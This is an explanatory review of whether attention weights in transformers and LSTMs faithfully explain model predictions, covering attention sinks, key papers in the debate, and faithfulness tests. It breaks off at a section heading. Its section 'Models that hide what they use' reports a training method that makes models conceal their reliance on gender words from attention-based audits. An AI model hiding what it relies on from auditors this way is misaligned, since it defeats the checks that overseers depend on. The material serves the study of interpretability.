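# Does the shape of attention in language models reflect their reasoning or only their input?

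## What an attention head computes and what it would mean to explain a model with it

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, moves information between the words of a text. For each text, the transformer produces large tables of numbers that record how much each word drew on each other word. These tables are easy to plot and often look meaningful, and people have long read them as explanations of what the model does. Researchers have debated whether this reading is justified. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the large literature on the question in *Is Attention Explanation?* and found that the separate communities working on it communicated too little.

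A newer version of the question concerns the whole table, read as a network with words as points and attention as links. If the network is well connected when a language model writes a proof, does that show good reasoning or only a certain kind of text? Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, ran a similar test by passing 454 proofs of competition problems, written in the formal language Lean, through seven models. Valid proofs gave better-connected networks than invalid ones. In one small model, a measure of connectivity separated the two groups by about three standard deviations, a very large difference. But people had written most of the valid proofs, and language models had written all of the invalid ones. Noël ran controls for this difference in authorship, but on much smaller samples. The seven models also only read the proofs, so any reasoning the networks reflect is involved in reading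 a proof rather than writing one.

### From tokens to attention weights

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, with several heads that work side by side, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. BERT, an older model used in much of the early research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for a single sentence.

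Inside a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. The value vector holds the information that moves if the match is good. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the total of its row, so that every row consists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. These numbers are the attention weights, and the full table of them is the head's attention pattern. Multiplying by $V$ adds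 up the value vectors in the proportions that the weights give.

Take the third token of a three-token text, with $d=4$ and the query $(1,1,1,1)$. Its row of the pattern comes out as follows.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 0) | (0.49, 0) |
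| 3 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.27) |

The head's result for the third token is the sum of the last column, about (0.56, 0.27). Token 1 gets two thirds of the attention but contributes least, because its value vector is tiny. If that value vector were (2, 0), the attention weights and any plot of them would stay the same, but the result would become (1.82, 0.27), about three times as long.

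Models that generate text add a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), the sum for token $i$ runs over the positions $j \leq i$, which leaves the upper triangle of the attention pattern empty. With three tokens, the first token's row is therefore always (1, 0, 0), and the second token divides its attention between the first token and itself. The mask thus fixes part of the pattern's shape regardless of the text. Early tokens can receive attention from almost every token, while the last token can receive it only from itself. BERT has no such mask, so its tokens attend in both directions.

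### What the pattern leaves out

A plot of the attention pattern omits the output matrix as well as the value vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split the work of a head into three steps. The head computes a value vector for each token, mixes these vectors according to the attention pattern, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix. The pattern enters only in the middle step. One set of learned matrices determines where a head takes information from, and another determines what it takes and what it writes. The paper's authors imagine running a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, recording all its attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the model's output scores are a linear function of the input tokens. The frozen patterns fix how much each head takes from each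 token, but the effect of what it takes depends on the head's value and output matrices and on the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores.

Each head in a layer independently adds its output to the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its result. A head may contribute nothing at some token because another head already does the same job there, and a later component can erase what an earlier one wrote. The MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, also read from and write to this stream, but attention patterns don't show what they do. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) also proved, in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, that quite different attention weights can produce the same output for texts above a certain length.

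In the first layer, attention to a position is attention to the token at that position. After that, the vector at each position also contains what earlier heads have moved there, and later heads attend to the mixture. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing by passing 408 short examples through BERT and calculating how sensitive each internal vector was to each input token. The token at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector there after one layer, 14.4% by layer 6, and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor in 30% of cases.

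Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original input token from its last-layer vector 93% of the time, using a simple learned linear map. The vector at a position can therefore identify its word even though most of its contents come from other positions. A line from "her" to "lawyer" in an attention plot may reflect information about the lawyer or something else that an earlier head stored at that position. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) raised the same problem in *Staying True to Your Word* for recurrent networks, which preceded transformers. In those networks, too, the attention weight applies to a word in its context, but people read it as a score for the word alone.

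In a well-studied case, Elhage and colleagues identified what they named induction heads. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token right after it, and raise the probability that this token comes next. If a text contains "Potters" once and the current token is a second "Pot", the head attends to the earlier "ters". Here the attention pattern explains the prediction well. But the head finds the right place only because a head in the previous layer has copied into each position information about the token before it. The earlier head's own pattern shows that it attends one step back, but not what the copying is for. Elhage and colleagues think attention patterns are straightforward to interpret where heads act in isolation and can mislead where heads build on each other. How often each happens in a large model has to be measured.

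### Attention sinks

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to exactly one in every row, even when no token is relevant. Most of the surplus weight goes to the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text that has no meaning of its own. A token that draws attention in this way, whatever the text says, is called an attention sink. This effect matters for anyone who measures whole attention patterns.

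In a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 405B, Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention went to the opening marker. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 46.7% across the layers of a standard model, and 83% in one layer.

The causal mask helps to explain why the first token gets this role. Every later position can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so it takes in nothing from the rest of the text. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), this makes it a natural anchor. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) documents that the first token also has an unusually small value vector, so attending to it adds very little to a head's output, as with token 1 in the worked example. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B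 that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the opening marker otherwise. The marker has the smallest value vector in their example, so the head does almost nothing when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

Mixing through many layers tends to make the vectors at different positions alike. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they let a head do nothing, which slows this down. When they changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B (such as "greatest" to "best"), the model's internal vectors changed much more if they had removed the opening marker.

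The strength of the sink depends on the architecture. Qiu and colleagues trained models with a small extra gate that can shut off a head's output, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated models did slightly better on most benchmarks. Other remedies work less well. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model with a dedicated, learnable place to put surplus attention, but the first token still acted as a sink in several heads. The gating result shows that two models of similar ability can have attention of very different overall shape, which is evidence against simply equating a good shape with good reasoning when comparing models. Comparing shapes within one model may still be informative.

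### Predicting, causing, explaining

"Attention reflects reasoning" can mean at least three things, and people often offer evidence for one of them as support for another.

The most modest claim is that attention predicts something about the output, such as whether an answer is correct. One can test this without changing the model, by computing a number from the attention patterns and comparing it with labels on new examples. Noël's main result is of this type, and Noël calls the method a correlation-based diagnostic rather than a causal one.

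A stronger claim is that attention helps cause the output. To test this, researchers have to intervene by removing a head or altering its attention pattern during a run, then check whether the output changes. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue that looking at attention patterns can suggest causal hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

The strongest claim is that attention explains the output, meaning that the pattern correctly describes how the model arrived at it. Playing a causal part in the output isn't enough. Removing the first few tokens from memory can make a model's output collapse, so attention to the sink certainly plays a causal part, but it reveals almost nothing about why the model gave one answer and not another. Prediction isn't enough either, and AlMarri (2026) insists on assessing prediction and explanation separately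 in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, a study of whether the shape of BERT's attention reveals which sentences are grammatical.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of the difference between plausible and faithful explanations. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately represents the process that produced the output. The paper illustrates the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could trust the answer when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its answer. The highlights also predict correctness perfectly, so the example is equally a warning about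 the modest claim.

A judge who sees a defendant's risk score with a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Even careful researchers can blur the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. Tutek and Šnajder define faithful attention as attention that falls mostly on words a human reader would call relevant to the task, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard measures plausibility. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a counterexample to it nearly always exists, and it is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

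### What attention adds to the text

Attention that reflects a model's reasoning also reflects its input. Once training has fixed the model's matrices, the text determines every attention weight, so attention can differ between two texts only if the texts differ. The objection that a signal "only reflects the input" is always true in this sense, but it settles little, because whether a proof is valid is also a fact about its text. The important question is whether attention carries information beyond the input features that anyone can identify without the model, such as length, format, wording or authorship.

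In Noël's data, connectivity separated valid from invalid proofs most strongly in the first layer of the smallest Llama model tested. Attention in that layer depends only on the tokens in the text and their positions, since no earlier layer has combined them. The separation there therefore looks more like a difference in wording or format than a trace of reasoning. The same objection doesn't apply to the later layers, where Noël also found large differences.

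But finding an input feature in an attention measurement is not enough reason to dismiss the measurement. AlMarri shows that a common summary of attention contains the exact number of tokens $n$. The summary includes both the sum $S$ and the mean $\bar{d}$ of $n-1$ link lengths, so $n = 1 + S/\bar{d}$. Yet length did not account for the summary's success at judging grammaticality. A simple classifier that saw only sentence length did no better than always guessing "acceptable", while the attention summary did clearly better.

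A more direct approach is to test whether attention improves on what is already known. In *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026) took four existing detectors of wrong steps in mathematical solutions, three of which read the model's internal vectors, and gave each an extra measure of the attention around each token. The detector that gained most rose from 0.293 to 0.347 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while simpler attention statistics raised it only to 0.310. Another detector rose from 0.299 to 0.304, a difference that chance could easily produce. So attention sometimes adds to the internal vectors, which is a demanding comparison. But Kim and colleagues did not compare this gain with the gain from adding plain features of the text, such as the length of a step or its place in the solution, even though their measure sums over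 neighbouring links, whose number grows as the solution gets longer.

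## The view that attention weights do not explain predictions

By 2019, researchers often illustrated a model's decision with a heatmap, a copy of the input text with darker shading on the words that received more attention. Readers tend to assume that the shaded words are responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) knew of no formal test of this assumption, so they ran one in *Attention is not Explanation*. They concluded that attention weights largely fail to explain predictions, and several later papers reached similar conclusions with other methods. Most of the models in these papers are far smaller than current ones, and many aren't transformers.

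Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should rank the words of a text in much the same order as other measures of importance do, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Much of the later dispute is about whether these requirements are fair.

### Attention compared with other importance scores

Most of Jain and Wallace's models used a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector, the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted states and passes the sum to an output layer. Each text therefore has one row of attention weights instead of a transformer's many tables, and the hidden states serve as the value vectors. For comparison, they also trained models with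 a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so no information moves between words before the attention layer.

The tasks included judging whether film reviews were positive, sorting news by topic, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average length of the texts ranged from 8 to about 2,200 tokens.

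Jain and Wallace compared attention with two standard importance scores. Leave-one-out removes a word, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. The gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the word's input, and they computed it with the attention weights held fixed. They used Kendall's τ to compare how attention and each score ranked the words. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A value of 0.37 means the rankings agree on the order of a little over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. Some of the average values were as follows.

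| Texts | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

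In the longer texts, nearly all of these correlations are statistically significant, so attention in the LSTM models does have some relation to importance, but a weak one. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. (The sentence-pair task was an exception.)

The many irrelevant words in a long text can lower these values of τ, because their order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. They leave open whether attention agrees with the other scores about the few most important words.

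The high correlations for the simple encoder largely follow from its design. If no information moves between words and the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient for a word is its attention weight multiplied by a term for the effect of its own vector, so gradients and attention weights will almost inevitably correlate. The effect of leaving out a word also grows with its weight in such a model. The contrast between the encoders therefore mainly suggests, as Jain and Wallace suspected, that the correlations are weaker for the LSTM because it mixes information between words before the attention layer.

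### Different weights, nearly the same prediction

One of Jain and Wallace's models gave a film review a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The word "waste" had a high attention weight, which looks like a sensible explanation for the score. But when Jain and Wallace moved the weight to quite different words, including "was", and left the rest of the model alone, the score was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights among the words changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

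They repeated the shuffling 100 times for every test text. In many texts the output hardly moved, even where one word had originally received most of the attention. They then searched deliberately for the most different weights that would keep the prediction. With $\hat\alpha$ for the original weights and $\tilde\alpha$ for the alternative ones, the search amounts to

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{such that}\quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\varepsilon .$$

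JSD (Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures the distance between two sets of weights, from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. TVD (total variation distance) measures the change in the predicted probabilities. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For a large share of texts, the search found weights whose distance from the original ones was close to the maximum.

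Such weights can exist for two reasons. In a yes-or-no classifier, the output layer turns each hidden state into a single score $s_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$. If the LSTM has encoded the negative sentiment in every hidden state, so that every score lies between −4.5 and −4.7, then any attention weights give an output of about 0.01. Confident predictions also change little when the average changes a lot. A weighted average of −5 gives a probability of 0.007 and an average of −8 gives 0.0003, which count as the same prediction because they differ by less than the tolerance of 0.01.

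The results were different for the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace guess that a few words in these records are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the model can't make the same prediction without attending to them. Attention seems to explain more when the evidence is concentrated in a few words.

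### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticized the alternative weights. Their first main objection was that Jain and Wallace had treated attention weights as independent numbers, although a trained component computes them and the rest of the model learned to work with that component. The second was that no actual model had produced the alternative weights, which the search had found separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 weights that feed into one number, so it is not surprising that the search found another combination. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention may provide *an* explanation without providing the only one, so an alternative doesn't refute it.

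Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on LSTM models for yes-or-no classification. They first replaced the learned attention with uniform weights to see whether the model needed attention. On the two news datasets, F1 (an accuracy score with a maximum of 1) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets because, they argued, attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. This removed the newsgroup posts, where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations.

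Next they trained the same model eight times from different random starting values to see how much the attention weights varied between runs. On the SST dataset of short film-review sentences, the weights stayed surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. But the variation can also count against attention as an explanation, because if retraining yields a model with similar predictions and a different heatmap, the heatmap is partly an accident of training. Sarthak Jain and Sarah Wiegreffe, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, later looked back on it in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). They mentioned high variation between random starts as a possible reason not to treat attention as a faithful explanation.

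For the remaining tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an "adversary", a complete model that learns to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention. For each text its training minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) grows as the two sets of weights move apart, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters relative to matching the predictions. They also built a simple model that sees each word without its context and takes its attention weights ready-made from elsewhere. If the LSTM's weights help this simple model, they must contain some information about which words matter. The table shows the F1 scores.

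| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with uniform weights on every dataset, and better than with weights it learned for itself. So attention weights aren't arbitrary. The model performed much worse with the adversary's weights, except on the anemia data, and Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversary's weights aren't an equally good explanation.

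That last step is doubtful, because a word's usefulness to a simple model that can't see context depends only on the word and the task, while faithfulness concerns how a particular LSTM reached its prediction. The adversary's hidden states may carry information from one word to another. Its attention could then correctly show which states it used and still be useless to a model without such states.

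The adversaries' results also give Jain and Wallace considerable support. On IMDB, one adversary's attention was an average distance of 0.615 from the original, close to the maximum, yet its F1 of 0.905 was as good as the original's. On diabetes, attention could move a distance of 0.409 without lowering F1, but at 0.646 F1 dropped to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the per-text search exaggerated how easy it is to manipulate attention, but they concede that their results are a reason for caution for anyone who looks to attention for the one true account of a model's decision.

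Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their arguments in a blog post. Jain and Wallace's side replied in another, which Jain and Wiegreffe summarise. The respondents agreed that researchers should study the attention model as a whole rather than one set of weights, but asked why people then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. They also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention reveals which of them the model used. That question is hard to avoid for anyone who wants a faithful explanation. The existence of other heatmaps matters much less for a plausible explanation, and part of the original disagreement was about which kind of explanation was at issue. By 2023 Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTM models can be a faithful explanation, depending on the dataset and the model.

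### Removing the items with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention identifies the important inputs to the attention layer itself. This is an easier task than identifying the important words of the text, because any mixing of words in earlier layers does not matter.

Serrano and Smith tested models that sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the rating that came with a review. Some models used two levels of attention, first over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences, while others used a single level over all words. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran the output layer.

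They first compared the effect of removing the highest weight with that of removing another weight picked at random. Removing the highest weight nearly always had the larger effect, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were almost equal. This is some evidence that attention weights explain predictions. But the recurrent models with two levels kept the same decision after either removal in 84% to 90% of texts, even though these models usually attend over ten sentences or fewer.

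Redundancy may explain part of this. If several sentences of a question are about sport, any one of them is enough to classify it, so removing the most important one won't change the model's decision. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items, from the highest attention weight down, until the decision changed, and then repeated this with other rankings. If another ranking can change the decision by removing fewer items, the attention ranking doesn't identify the smallest set that the decision depends on.

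Attention usually beat a random order but did worse than a ranking by gradients, which here measure how strongly the model's decision responds to a small change in each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder to mix words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it won at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. Redundancy can't account for the difference, because both rankings face the same redundancy in the same texts. The gradient has an advantage, since it directly estimates what changing a weight does to the decision, but attention is still clearly the worse ranking of importance.

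In many models, Serrano and Smith also had to remove a very large number of items before the classification changed. For some combinations of model, dataset and ranking, at least half of the texts kept their classification until nearly every item was gone. Softmax tends to produce a few large weights and a long tail of tiny ones. The removals often had to reach deep into that tail, although the few large weights give the impression that a few items decide the classification.

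Decisions changed much sooner with encoders that mixed each word only with its near neighbours, and sooner still with encoders that did no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. Attention also looked much better with the simple encoder in Jain and Wallace's results.

### Models that hide what they use

Jain and Wallace's alternative weights came from no real model, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries moved attention away from wherever it had been before. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tried something closer to what a dishonest developer might want, which is a model that uses certain words and appears not to. They added a penalty to ordinary training,

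$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log\big(1-\alpha^{\top}m\big),$$

where $m$ marks the forbidden words with a 1 and all others with a 0. The product $\alpha^{\top}m$ is then the total attention on forbidden words, and the penalty rises steeply as this total approaches 1.

In one task, a model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues selected the data so that gender was a strong clue, and labelled words such as "she" and "Mr." as forbidden. BERT classified 97.2% of the biographies correctly, or 95.0% when trained on texts without the gender words. When training penalised attention to these words, their average share of attention fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, and accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Because an auditor might check each head separately instead of the average, Pruthi and colleagues also penalised the head that attended most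 to forbidden words. Its share fell from 99.7% to under 0.001%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

In a second task, the label depended entirely on the pronouns in the text. BERT's attention to the pronouns fell from 80.8% to under 0.001%, but it got 99.9% of the labels right. No model got above 73% without the pronouns, so BERT must have continued to use them.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which the smaller models managed this, neither of which shows up in a heatmap. An LSTM can move the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When they cut off all remaining attention to the pronouns in a trained LSTM model, it still classified over 99% of texts correctly. A model that attends directly to separate word vectors can't move information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. That model had instead made the vectors of the forbidden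 words much longer, so that they still had a large effect when multiplied by a tiny weight.

The trick didn't always work. For sentiment analysis with an irrelevant sentence attached to each review, the two smaller models lost much of their accuracy when they were made to hide attention to the review, while BERT's accuracy stayed above 90%.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students 50 biographies with highlighted words for each of three models, all of which relied on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, but 0% when they saw the manipulated attention. They also rated how well the highlights captured the reasons for the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The manipulated attention got 2.67, not far below the 3.00 for ordinary attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary got 1.00, because it tended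 to put all its attention on one meaningless word. The sample was very small, but the students' answers were nearly unanimous.

These results make attention weights a poor basis for an audit if the developer has a reason to cheat. They are weaker evidence about models that nobody has tampered with. Without the penalty, the LSTM model put 50.3% of its attention on gender words, which made up only 6.5% of the text, so a heatmap would have revealed the bias. Pruthi and colleagues write that any insight from attention depends on knowing the model's training objective.

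### What carries over to transformers

A transformer has many heads in many layers, so it isn't clear which attention weights should serve as the explanation. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a Llama model with 13 billion parameters produces about 160,000 rows of attention weights for a text of 100 tokens (40 layers, 40 heads per layer, and one row per token in each head). To make a heatmap from BERT, people often averaged the heads in the last layer and used only the row for the special classification token.

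Since attention weights are never negative, they also can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for this problem. It takes the input with the largest explanation weight, $x^*$, removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

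$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

Liu and colleagues count it as a violation when the weight is positive but $\Delta C$ is negative, because the model has become more confident without the input that supposedly explained its answer. They averaged over three ways of removing an input, since a text with part of it missing may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

Raw attention violated the test in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news and 40% on questions about images. In one Yelp review that the model classed as negative, attention highlighted both "good service" and "horrible garbage", although the praise counted against that classification. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which, unlike the weight, has a sign, cut the violations to 2%, 3% and 6%. Liu and colleagues tested transformers only on the image questions, where raw attention in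 one of them violated the test about 40% of the time.

The test uses only the sign of $\Delta C$, so it counts a violation even if the confidence rises by a negligible amount. Some violations may therefore involve inputs that get a lot of attention but have almost no effect, like attention sinks, rather than inputs that oppose the answer. The attention weight is misleading in both cases, but giving a high weight to a word with almost no effect is a different kind of mistake from giving one to a word with the opposite effect.

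Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out mathematically how both mistakes arise. Their model is a transformer reduced to one attention layer and a linear output. With a single head, a query $q$, a value vector $v_t$ for each token and output weights $w$, the gradient with respect to the token's input vector $e_t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}w+\frac{w\cdot(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt d}\,W_k^{\top}q\right],$$

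where $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of all value vectors, and $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term in the brackets reflects that changing a token changes its value vector. The second reflects that it also changes the token's key, and with it the attention weights. Both terms scale with $\alpha_t$, which helps to explain why attention and gradients correlate in shallow models. But the brackets also contain the value and output weights, which a heatmap ignores.

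Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar formula for LIME, a widely used method that deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts, the importance that LIME gives to a word is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,w\cdot(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha'_t v'_t),$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $v'_t$ belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position. Suppose the placeholder contributes nothing, one word has an attention weight of 0.6 and $w\cdot v_t=-1$, and another has a weight of 0.2 and $w\cdot v_t=5$. The contributions $\alpha_t\,w\cdot v_t$ are then −0.6 and +1.0. The prediction comes out positive because of the second word, while attention highlights the first, which opposes it. And if $w\cdot v_t=0$, the word contributes nothing, however much attention it gets.

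Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights, though LIME's results depend on the choice of placeholder. They derived their formulas for one layer, without the skip connections and nonlinear steps of a real transformer, and they warn that the link between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models. But a deeper model has more places where later steps can cancel or reverse what attention has gathered, so there's little reason to expect raw weights to be more informative there.

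Attention rollout, a common attempt to deal with depth, multiplies the attention patterns of successive layers to trace how much of each input token could have reached the final layer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout scores with leave-one-out scores on BERT. The Pearson correlation was 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB, which is practically no relation. The paper attributes this to what rollout omits, including the value vectors and the MLP layers.

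They had more success with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output score and divides it backwards through the layers until every input token has a share. One version, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance at each attention step to the attention weights and half to the value vectors. Another, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and gives all of the relevance to the value vectors. On SST, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On IMDB, it was 0.25 and 0.26. Attention still matters in CP-LRP, because the weights determine how much relevance each value vector gets. The results suggest that attention weights become more informative when combined with the value vectors they multiply.

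In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against using attention to explain transformer predictions are mistaken. They compute an "efficient attention" that keeps only the effective components of the attention matrices, and report that it gives minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output in tasks that need context. Even if they are right, their result supports using this processed form of attention rather than the raw weights shown in a typical heatmap.

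### Are gradients and leave-one-out the right standard?

Several of these experiments test whether attention weights agree with gradient or leave-one-out scores. Disagreement counts against attention only if those scores are themselves close to the truth. Jain and Wallace explicitly say they do not treat the scores as ground truth. Their argument is that attention agrees poorly with both, while the two mostly agree with each other.

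That agreement doesn't seem to hold in transformers. In BERT tests by You and colleagues, integrated gradients, a refined method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, had a correlation with leave-one-out of −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB, no better than attention rollout. Jain and Wallace used plain gradients and a different correlation measure, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports a general lack of correlation among explanation methods, particularly in complex settings. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the same research group had already argued that agreement between methods shouldn't serve as a criterion unless the true explanation is known.

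Leave-one-out works poorly when evidence is redundant. If two sentences each suffice to show that a text is about sport, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the answer depends entirely on them. Leave-one-out also did surprisingly badly on another test by You and colleagues. They removed words in the order of importance each method assigned, which should ruin the prediction quickly, and then in reverse order, which should keep it intact longer. A larger gap between the two results means a better ranking. On IMDB, the gap was 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. It was 1.47 for attention rollout and −0.72 for integrated gradients, so attention did better than a gradient method here.

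Relevance propagation is not a safe replacement either. You et al. show that AttnLRP can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. For the product 2 × 3 × 4, its rule assigns the three inputs relevance of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. Leave-one-out gives all three inputs the same score in both cases.

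The correlation experiments are therefore weaker evidence against attention than they first appeared. A low correlation shows that attention and leave-one-out measure different things, but a further argument is needed to show that attention is the one that's wrong. The experiments that shuffle the weights, remove items until the decision changes, or train a model to hide its attention don't assume that leave-one-out is correct, because they measure effects on the output directly.

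A stricter test of attention uses tasks in which the important words are known in advance, like those Pruthi and colleagues built. Their models without the penalty show how ordinary attention does on this test. In the pronoun task, the two smaller models put 97% to 99% of their attention on the pronouns, and BERT's heads averaged 81%. When a recurrent model with attention learned to copy a sequence of words, 98.8% of its attention fell on the word it had to copy. Another task attached an irrelevant sentence to each film review, so only the review, which makes up 45.5% of the text, contains evidence of its sentiment. BERT classified 90.8% of these texts correctly, but on average its heads put just 59% of their attention on the review.

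## The view that attention patterns explain part of the computation once interventions confirm it

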